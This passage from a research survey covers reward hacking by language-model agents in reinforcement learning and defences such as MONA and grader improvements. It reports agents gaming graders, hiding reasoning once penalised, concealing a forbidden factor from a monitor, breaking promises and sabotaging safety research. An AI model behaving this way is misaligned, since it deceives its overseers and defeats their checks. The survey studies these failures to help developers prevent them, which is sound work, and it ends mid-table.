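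A grader can also harm training by overlooking bad steps. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on coding, command-line work and office tasks such as managing email and calendars. For the office tasks, a language model helped score each finished attempt but was too lenient about failed tool calls. At update 93, one attempt earned the full reward even though the software had rejected malformed calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two updates later, the software rejected calls in all 256 office attempts used for training, and in 94.3% of their turns. The agent could no longer do the work, and its reward collapsed.

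The researchers made the grader require evidence from successful tool calls. They also went back to earlier versions of the agent and added safeguards one after another.

| Resumed from | Added safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Update 70 | Each malformed call costs 0.1, but the reward can't go below 0 | The agent got worse again at update 146 |
| Update 130 | Half as much text and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | Training collapsed at update 187 |
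| Update 170 | The first malformed call ends the attempt with a reward of 0 | Training was stable through update 270 |

The 0.1 penalty is a simple step reward, and it wasn't enough, possibly because the total reward can't fall below 0. After ten malformed calls, an attempt's reward is already 0, so further mistakes can't lower it. If every attempt at a task has at least ten, they all receive 0, and training can't favour the ones with fewer mistakes. The final rule is much harsher, but it clearly separates attempts with a malformed call from those without one.

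Whether this agent was gaming its grader is debatable. Malformed calls probably didn't help it earn reward, but they lowered its reward too little for training to eliminate them. The grader also scored whole attempts, so the case is better evidence about lenient language-model judges in general than about PRMs. A step grader that was equally lenient about malformed calls would have the same problem at every step.

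### When the grader reads the agent's reasoning

Many graders read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), altering only the reasoning text in 800 web trajectories raised language-model judges' false approvals by up to 90%. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to describe its work more favourably instead of doing it better.

Another danger is that penalizing bad reasoning may teach a model to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

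This is a form of step grading, because the penalty is a negative reward for the reasoning part of the trajectory, based on its content. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Suppose an agent working on the billing program writes that it will add a special case for the test customers, and then does so. A penalty on that sentence discourages the agent from writing it. An agent that adds the special case without mentioning it avoids the penalty, so training can favour hiding the shortcut even if nobody intended this.

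Google cited this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can instead grade the action itself, as He and colleagues did when they had a language model judge each proposed click. A grader that looks at the code can penalize the special case whether or not the agent mentioned it. Developers can then use the reasoning to find problems the grader missed, but they lose some of that ability if training teaches the model to leave things out.

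### Changing how training uses the scores

One type of remedy keeps the same grader but reduces how much a policy can gain by exploiting its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues argued for using the minimum of the step scores instead of the sum, and they built a training method called PURE on this idea. Training on the sum collapsed almost immediately. Policies trained on the minimum reasoned about as well as policies trained on verified answers and needed only about 30% as many training steps.

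The minimum also produced the empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways. Cheng and colleagues' best model started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that could already solve many problems, while Tiwari and colleagues used a much weaker policy on very hard problems. PURE also applies the minimum separately at each step, using only the scores from that step onward. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters most. In either case, the minimum alone doesn't require a policy to reach an answer.

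Cheng and colleagues got their best results by adding about 10% verified-answer reward to the PRM's scores. This reduced the remaining reward hacking, and the resulting model averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

### Training the grader to find harder mistakes

Another approach is to improve the grader. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a PRM against a second model that is trained to fool it. The second model rewrites a correct step from a solution. It receives +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for an incorrect one. As both models improve, the mistakes become more subtle.

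Models guided by the resulting PRM were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest competing PRM. Juneja and colleagues used the PRM only to guide the models' choice of steps on test problems. They did not train a policy on its scores, and that training would put much more pressure on the PRM's weaknesses.

The training also covers only some of the ways to fool a PRM. The second model learns to write wrong steps that look right, but a model can also fool a PRM without writing a wrong step. Examples are the empty sentence, splitting a solution and solving an extra problem. A fixed set of rules compares a rewritten step with a reference solution to decide whether it is really wrong, so mistakes in those rules can also end up in the PRM.

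A grader can also keep learning while the policy trains. Wang and Wang's team had human criticism for only part of their data, so they trained a grader to predict the process reward for the rest. The grader became less accurate as the policy's writing changed if they left it fixed, but stayed accurate if they kept retraining it on the policy's latest work. The retraining compared the policy's new criticism with human reviewers' criticism of the same responses, so it relied on judgements the policy couldn't influence.

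### Rewarding progress that a rule can recognize

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a grader's judgment with milestones in training agents to operate phone apps. When an agent completes a task, a language model turns the attempt into a list of key events, such as clicking the search button. Later attempts earn extra reward for reaching these milestones in order, and the list changes if an agent finds a better route.

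In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones the agent reached, and the milestone steps earn a little more. The agent also receives an outcome reward, and the milestone rewards shrink as training continues. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on AndroidWorld tasks and had not seen the MobileMiniWob++ tasks.

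| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones and outcome reward | 44.0% | 61.1% |

On AndroidWorld, training with the process reward worked less well than training with the outcome reward, and training with milestones worked better than either. The order was different on the unfamiliar tasks, where training on outcomes alone made the model worse than it was before training.

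Milestones are easier to check than a judge's general impression, but they are still a proxy. The method compares a description of each action with the text of the next milestone and counts a match if they are similar enough, so an action could match the words without achieving what the milestone stands for. The milestones also come from attempts that passed the outcome check. If an earlier agent passed the billing program's tests by special-casing the test customers, a milestone might be "add exceptions for these customers", and the method would reward later agents for taking the same shortcut.

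### Adding an outcome reward

Adding an outcome reward most directly addresses Tiwari and colleagues' results, because an empty sentence doesn't solve the problem and so wouldn't earn that reward. The step scores also need a limit, like the one in *Lean4AgenticRL*, so that they can't outweigh the reward for success.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter condition for their judge model. It earns nothing for good criticism unless it also chooses the better response:

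| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, poor criticism | 1 |
| Right choice, good criticism | 1 + a bonus of up to 1 |

The model trained this way averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks. (The paper gives 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The average was 62.8% when the model could earn the bonus after a wrong choice and 61.6% without any process reward. Withholding the bonus after a wrong choice therefore made only a small difference to the final scores, but without this condition the policy stopped improving late in training. The condition also removes step rewards on problems that the policy never gets right, where they could have helped it learn.

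Outcome checks also have loopholes. In an early run of *Maco-RL*, agents had to build new software features, and some found copies of the finished code that the developers had accidentally left in the environment. This happened in 12.3% of all attempts and 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. The copied code passed the tests because it worked. Zhang and colleagues removed the copies they had identified. A step grader that checked the agents' actions could also have detected where the code came from.

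An outcome check and a step grader can each catch exploits that the other misses. Suppose 10% of an agent's shortcuts pass the outcome check and 20% satisfy the step grader. If the two checks err independently, 2% of the shortcuts get past both. But if every shortcut that passes the outcome check also satisfies the grader, 10% get past both.

None of these remedies removes the second proxy, because the reward still depends on a grader that makes mistakes, and even 2% leaves some for training to exploit. The remedies make the mistakes harder to exploit, sometimes so much harder that doing the task becomes the easier way to earn the reward. This probably happened in *ScalePRM*. Once the policy could no longer add an easier problem, it earned more reward by solving the one it was given, and its accuracy rose.

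Whether a model learns to solve the task or game the grader depends on the model as well as the grader. An AIME problem was too hard for Tiwari and colleagues' small model, so getting a high score from the PRM was easier than finding the answer. A more capable model would find more of the answers, but it might also find exploits that a weaker one would never try. In the billing program, it could write a patch that passes the faulty tests and add a convincing comment that calls it a general fix. The patch would then satisfy both graders while most customers still got the wrong date.

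## Experiments that separate step rewards from short-sighted training

The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps, starting with the action's own, whose rewards count toward that action's credit. At a horizon of 1, an action gets credit only for its own reward, while at a horizon of 40, the first action in a 40-step attempt gets credit for every reward. Step rewards arrive more often than outcome rewards, but they do not by themselves shorten the horizon. Suppose the bug-fixing agent does something at step 5 that makes the tests easier to pass at step 40. Ordinary training gives step 5 credit for the passing tests, even if a grader has already scored step 5 separately.

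| | Actions get credit for later rewards | Actions get credit only for their own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward at the end** | Training on test results alone | Only the last action learns anything |
| **Reward at every step** | Training on outcome and step rewards together, as in *Lean4AgenticRL* | MONA |

In *MONA*, named for its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared the two cells in the bottom row. In their main experiments, they gave both kinds of training the same rewards and changed only the horizon.

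Ordinary training looks for the action at step t with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. MONA looks for the action that maximizes:

r_t + approval_t

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must make the forecast without seeing the action's eventual results. The researchers split each attempt into single steps and train on each step as if it were a complete attempt.

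A MONA agent can still carry out long plans. *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the work, distinguishes between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimization. An ordinary agent can discover by trial and error that a strange early move leads to more reward later, whereas a MONA agent learns an early move only if the overseer expects it to help. Byrnes asked in a comment on the post whether this was the process supervision that Karnofsky had described to him, and the team replied that it was the same idea.

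### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, an agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In *multi-step reward hacking*, it follows an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps to get a high return.

Special-casing the test customers in one edit is a single-step hack. A multi-step hack could occur if the agent had to write some of the billing program's tests itself. At step 5, it might write tests that hardly check the due dates, and at step 30, write code that passes them but gets most dates wrong. The weak tests would gain the agent nothing without the later code, and that code would fail thorough tests.

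Multi-step hacks are harder to detect because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one or lead to a situation no overseer has seen before. A single step can also do less damage. The researchers therefore aim to turn the problem of multi-step hacking into the easier one of single-step hacking, though they call this a pragmatic argument.

Their Theorem 3.1 states what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of action. For an ordinary agent, one such path is:

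action → next state → later states → later rewards

The agent therefore has an incentive to control everything along the path, including the state of the tests when it comes to write the code. For a MONA agent, the paths are shorter:

action → next state → immediate reward

action → next state → approval

Later rewards don't count towards this action, so the agent has no incentive to prepare for them. It does have an incentive to control the approval, for example by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well. The proof only involves tracing the arrows, and it depends mainly on the assumption that no arrow runs from later events to the approval.

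### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

1. The model read a problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
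2. The model saw the problem and its own tests, and wrote code. It earned the share of its tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for the code's length.

A simplified example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose that thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and that the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the totals are:

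| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests by 0.40. The reward for the tests can't make up the difference, because it is worth at most 0.10, and giving it more weight wouldn't help while both kinds of test score the same. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.09 whether the tests are easy or thorough, so nothing pushes the model towards easy ones. If the grader scored thorough tests even slightly higher, training would favour them.

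The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. For the first 300 to 400 updates, both kinds of agent learned to make fewer obvious mistakes, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about update 500, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned a fixed value.

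The ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents but did much worse on the held-out tests, where the MONA agents kept improving. Both groups tried the multi-step hack during training, so lack of exposure does not explain why the MONA agents avoided it.

Two features of the set-up may have affected the size of the gap. The length penalty took between 0.2 and 1.0 off a typical answer's score, as much as passing every test could add, which made very short wrong code more rewarding. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, while the model learned nothing new under MONA.

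### Horizons and bad forecasts on a small grid

The second experiment used a simple grid world, which let the researchers try many horizons. An agent on a four-by-four board can push two boxes into a hole, but the developers want it to push in only one. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01.

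Suppose the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25. The intended solution earns 0.90 and the hack 1.75, so an agent that plans over the whole attempt should block the camera. An agent with a horizon of 1 has no reason to block it, because moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward. The approval in this experiment came from a policy that solved the task as intended, so it favoured moves towards that solution.

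With accurate approval, agents at a horizon of 1 behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the researchers released for neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

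Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack about as fast as a new agent learned the task. The agent already knew the hack, so this is good evidence that it stopped hacking because its incentives had changed.

They then added random noise to the approval. A move in the right direction saves only 0.01 in penalties, so a little noise can make a wrong move look better. When the noise was large, the agents with the shortest horizons often failed to finish the task. Longer horizons helped because agents could then learn from the actual reward for reaching the hole, but horizons that were too long led to the hack again. Even with a lot of noise, agents did well without hacking at some intermediate horizon.

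The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could have longer horizons before they began to hack. Developers of real agents wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess conservatively.

### A loan decision with a forbidden factor

The remaining experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized a loan application and then, shown only the summary, accepted or rejected the application. A second model penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

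A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training took the agent above this limit in all five runs, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent stayed near 0.4, and the change made little difference to its score.

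The monitor's penalty may not explain why the model hid its use of nationality, though Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning may have taught a model to hide things. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality in its decisions without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this influenced what it tried in training. Removing a penalty on reasoning may therefore not be enough to keep a model from hiding its reasoning.

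The loan hack was also less clearly a multi-step hack at first. Early in training, the ordinary agent's summaries influenced the decisions of an untrained copy of the model nearly as much as they influenced the agent's own. The agent learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way only later in training. MONA prevented both versions because it gave the summary no credit for the decision.

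### When the approval comes from results

A developer might want to replace the overseer's forecast with something more objective. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the result was used as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained at a horizon of 1, but it again learned the hack of writing summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

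In the causal diagram, this adds a path from the summary to the approval through the frozen model's decision. The agent no longer has a reason to cooperate with its own later steps, but it has the same reason to steer the frozen model that now takes those steps.

A Monte Carlo step label has the same structure, because it is calculated from the results of sampled continuations and so includes the later reward that the short horizon was supposed to leave out. Suppose three of eight continuations pass after the billing agent writes thorough tests, and all eight pass after it writes easy ones. The labels are 0.375 and 1, so even an agent with a horizon of 1 learns to write easy tests.

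Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out computing approval with *Math-Shepherd*'s labels or similar methods. They used continuations directly, without training a PRM on them, so applying their result to PRMs is an inference. A PRM could fail to reward a set-up that never occurred in its training data. But if developers kept retraining it on the policy's latest attempts, it would learn that easy tests lead to success.

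One of their theorems leads to the same conclusion. If the approval is the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for the full reward. They present this as good news because it shows that short-sighted training need not lead to poor performance. However, the best policy for the camera world's actual reward blocks the camera, so approval computed from that reward would teach the agent to block it too. MONA was safe there because its approval came from a policy that solved the intended task.

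The paper ranks ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer produces the approval | How preparing a hack could pay off |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | By misleading the overseer |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be to the agent | By misleading the overseer |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | If the forecaster expects the hack to raise the reward |
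| Finishes the task in a simulation | If the action steers the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Much as in ordinary training, if the simulation is accurate |
| Waits for the real result | Exactly as in ordinary training |

Monte Carlo labels belong near the fourth row if a fixed model writes the continuations, and near the fifth if the current policy does. The method in the first row is safe but restrictive, because the agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out. The main experiments used the method in the second row.

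This ranking conflicts with a common way to improve PRMs. According to *The Horizon Gap*, PRMs without an external check tend to reward steps that merely look right, so a method called GroundedPRM bases its scores on both a check of each step and a search through possible continuations. Scoring steps by their later results helps protect against persuasive nonsense, but it can again reward multi-step hacks. Checking whether a step did what the agent said it would carries less risk, because the check needn't look far ahead. In the discussion of the blog post, the MONA team likewise suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of a click so that it wouldn't approve obvious mistakes.

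### Work since MONA

Direct follow-up is scarce. Heath reran the simplest version of the camera experiment and used the released data to confirm the neural-network result, without repeating the full training. He then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One small model estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates was the reward.

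In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath's approval models also learned from examples of the hack. MONA is meant for hacks that developers can't recognize, since they could penalize recognizable ones in other ways.

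A study of video-editing agents, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), gives further evidence that frequent rewards are not enough. The agents trained with GRPO on an outcome reward plus a step reward from a judge. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Agents trained with a fixed weight on the step reward did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone on all but one type of task.

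The researchers reduced the problem by fading out the step reward between updates 20 and 30. This is roughly the opposite of MONA, which keeps the overseer's judgement of each step and gives early actions no credit for the outcome. The difference makes sense because the video agents were satisfying a weak step grader, while the agents that wrote their own tests were corrupting the outcome. A developer who doesn't know which is less reliable, the step grader or the outcome, can't tell from these experiments whether to shorten the horizon.

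Other recent work tries to connect early actions more closely to later results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for refining each step's estimated value using the attempt's outcome. This should help an agent learn which early steps were useful, but if the final check has a loophole, it should also identify the steps that made it possible to exploit. Research on defences is less advanced. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence but leaves training over several turns for future work, noting that hacking may become more pronounced there.

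### What a short horizon leaves in place

The MONA experiments provide strong evidence for the narrow claim that a short training horizon can prevent multi-step hacks that no overseer has detected. When the researchers held the step rewards fixed, ordinary training produced such hacks and short-horizon training didn't. But they had designed the tasks to make hacking likely and easy to see, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. In another task, two agents bid against each other in auctions and could have colluded to keep prices low. Neither kind of training led to stable collusion, so that task couldn't show a benefit from MONA.

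Agents trained with MONA can still use hacks that take a single step. Some of the agents that wrote their own tests also wrote code that listed the expected answers, which takes one step. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did not. In the billing program, if the reward for an edit came from the tests, special-casing the test customers in that one edit would be just as rewarding under MONA as under ordinary training.

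An agent can also still gain by pleasing its approver. One commenter on the blog post worried that a computer-using agent would learn actions that impress its judges without getting anything done. The team replied that a fairly weak agent might click on some wrong links, but its overseer would see the mistake in the record and approve of going back. Caleb Biddulph, another member of the team, thought that a weeks-long result would be easier to fake than a single step. Neither reply rules out that a capable agent could learn what its overseer consistently misjudges, as the policies in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments learned what their PRMs misjudged.

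The protection therefore depends on the size of a step. If a step covers an hour of work, a whole hack can fit inside it, and a horizon of 1 doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are too small to do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, those steps might have to be short, so the overseer would have more of them to judge.

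MONA may also make agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gets at least as much measured reward as an expert if the approval equals the expert's own expected later reward. Even so, in early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could monitor well enough.

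A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack could look good to the overseer for some other reason, leaving the agent to find only the rest. Reward also doesn't always change smoothly with horizon. The paper gives an example in which an agent with a horizon of 1 happens to take a path worth 91 points, while one with a horizon of 2 takes a path worth −91.

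Finally, the theorem concerns incentives in training, and a model's goals can differ from what training rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could think about its own aims during a task and choose an action that commits its later steps to them. Training at a horizon of 1 wouldn't reward this plan for its later success, but the habits that training did reward might still lead to it. Approval could also encourage a longer-term aim, if Byrnes is right that a model rewarded for predicting what an overseer hopes for may come to value the same outcome.

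The experiments measured whether agents hacked tasks like those they had trained on, which is evidence about behaviour that the reward directly affected. A schemer that did good work to reach deployment would receive full approval at every step, so shortening the horizon would not select against it.

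## Measurements of what trained models pursue

As long as the grader is correct, reward curves and success rates can't distinguish a model that pursues task completion from one that pursues the grader's approval. The two would behave differently if the grader rewarded something other than completing the task.

One way to test whether a model pursues reward or what the user wants is to state in the prompt that the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that capable models can recognize this as a test. In one trial, a model sided with the users because, according to its reasoning, graders would reward that choice.

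Reading the model's reasoning also misses some cases where it targets the grader. When the same team tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, the reasoning discussed the grader in 30–32% of attempts, but the final action targeted it in 39–42%.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers that present a false claim as fact. Other researchers had found that models trained this way tend to act as if the claim were true.

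They trained two copies of each model on opposite accounts. In one set of documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measurement is:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when the users prefer them)

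If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of tasks and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

The documents need two opposed parties because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. If the documents had only one party, a model that follows the grader could likewise be doing so to serve its users.

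The researchers used three coding-style choices with no right answer and four sources of preferences about them: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The documents describe these preferences but never show an AI model acting on them, because the model being studied might simply imitate the example.

This measures reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, whatever a model's reason for wanting approval.

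### Models with known aims

To check the method, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party that the copy had learned to please. The copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against the users.

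The method did less well with the user-pleasing copy, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training didn't move it far enough towards the users. That is plausible, but it makes the size of any single gap hard to interpret. The documents about one party might also be more convincing than those about another. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, since both versions are given the same documents.

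### The o3 checkpoints

OpenAI saved copies of o3, called checkpoints, during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested four of them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, the leadership or EU law.

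The gaps between the other parties changed little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at using what they had read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on a set of longer programming exercises.

The promise task also allowed the team to test honesty. To finish its work, the model needs a restricted editing tool, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep the promise and admit failure, or break it and finish. The team trained an early and a late checkpoint on documents that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, and measured how often each broke the promise:

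| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. When it kept its promise, it went against the leadership's wishes as the documents described them. In one transcript, the model wrote that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would run unit tests, then broke the promise.

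The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it that behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty is what changed the rate. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty.

A second task, in which the model is pressured to falsify safety reports for an airline, gave a similar result. But the honesty experiments have weaker controls than the coding-style experiments. They compared only the grader and the leadership, and the documents described situations much like the promise task.

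Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

### After training on tasks that reward cheating

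The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks they could pass by tampering with the tests. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour, across all three opposing parties, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

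The documents never mentioned the models' hacks, and choosing between loops and comprehensions is unrelated to tampering with tests. The researchers therefore think the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Redwood Research had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5, and that judgment is consistent with the gaps.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov reach a more cautious conclusion. They trained the same two base models on a varied set of hackable programming tasks. The models learned to hack and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings, but they often gave up after trying one exploit. In a maze task, the models could look for the file that set their reward. They rarely looked, but exploited what they found when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models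 had learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, since a strong general drive for reward should have made them search harder.

The two findings may be compatible, because a model could readily do what it believes the grader rewards without working hard to discover new ways of earning reward. Switching from loops to comprehensions is easy once a model believes the grader prefers them, but finding an unknown loophole takes effort and skill.

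In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal model activity associated with reward hacking on programming tasks. Suppressing it also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language. This is some evidence that hacking in the two domains shares a mechanism, though that mechanism need not be a desire for reward.

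### What the gap can miss

A small gap may mean that a model isn't trying to satisfy its grader, or that the training on documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it gave reliable results. Even then, models that could state the new facts when asked sometimes failed to use them during a task. This problem seemed worse in complex environments, so the measurement may be least reliable on the long tasks for which developers most want step graders. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

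Most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from one training run of one model family. Each rate also comes from one round of document training. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%, so random variation is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger.

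### Whether gaming a reward leads to other misconduct

A model that learns to game one reward might also misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described hacks to models in prompts or synthetic documents, then trained the models on hackable programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The models learned to hack, and in unrelated tests they also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people.

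Researchers who repeated the experiment on open models have found less consistent effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo and gpt-oss models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the increase in misconduct came from two of their tests, including one in which the model can frame a colleague for a violation. After learning about the hacks from documents and then training on hackable tasks, one 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts in one run and 39% in a second run with a different random seed. Its average misconduct across all the tests was only 12.8% and 10.0% in those runs. gpt-oss-120b showed little increase in misconduct when it learned about the hacks from its prompt.

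In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model learned to hack, at about the time the hacking began.

By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct beyond reward hacking. This may be because nobody had told their models about the hacks. A prompt or document that explains reward hacking could lead a model to recognize it as a kind of bad behaviour, whereas a model that finds the tricks by itself may learn only the tricks. Their training may also have been too weak. Both models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so they weren't immune to misalignment.

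A model can also pick up reward hacking from examples, without any training on it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed models ten programs that a reward-hacking agent had written for other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 85% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. A single hack is therefore weak evidence about the aims a model acquired in training, because the model may have copied an example it was shown.

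### Instructions that change what a hack means

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a prompt describing hacking as acceptable could stop it from spreading to other misconduct. The model still hacks, but it no longer has to disobey anyone to do so. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Later experiments varied both the message and how the model received it:

| What the model learned about hacking | Study | Effect on hacking | Other effects |
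|---|---|---|---|
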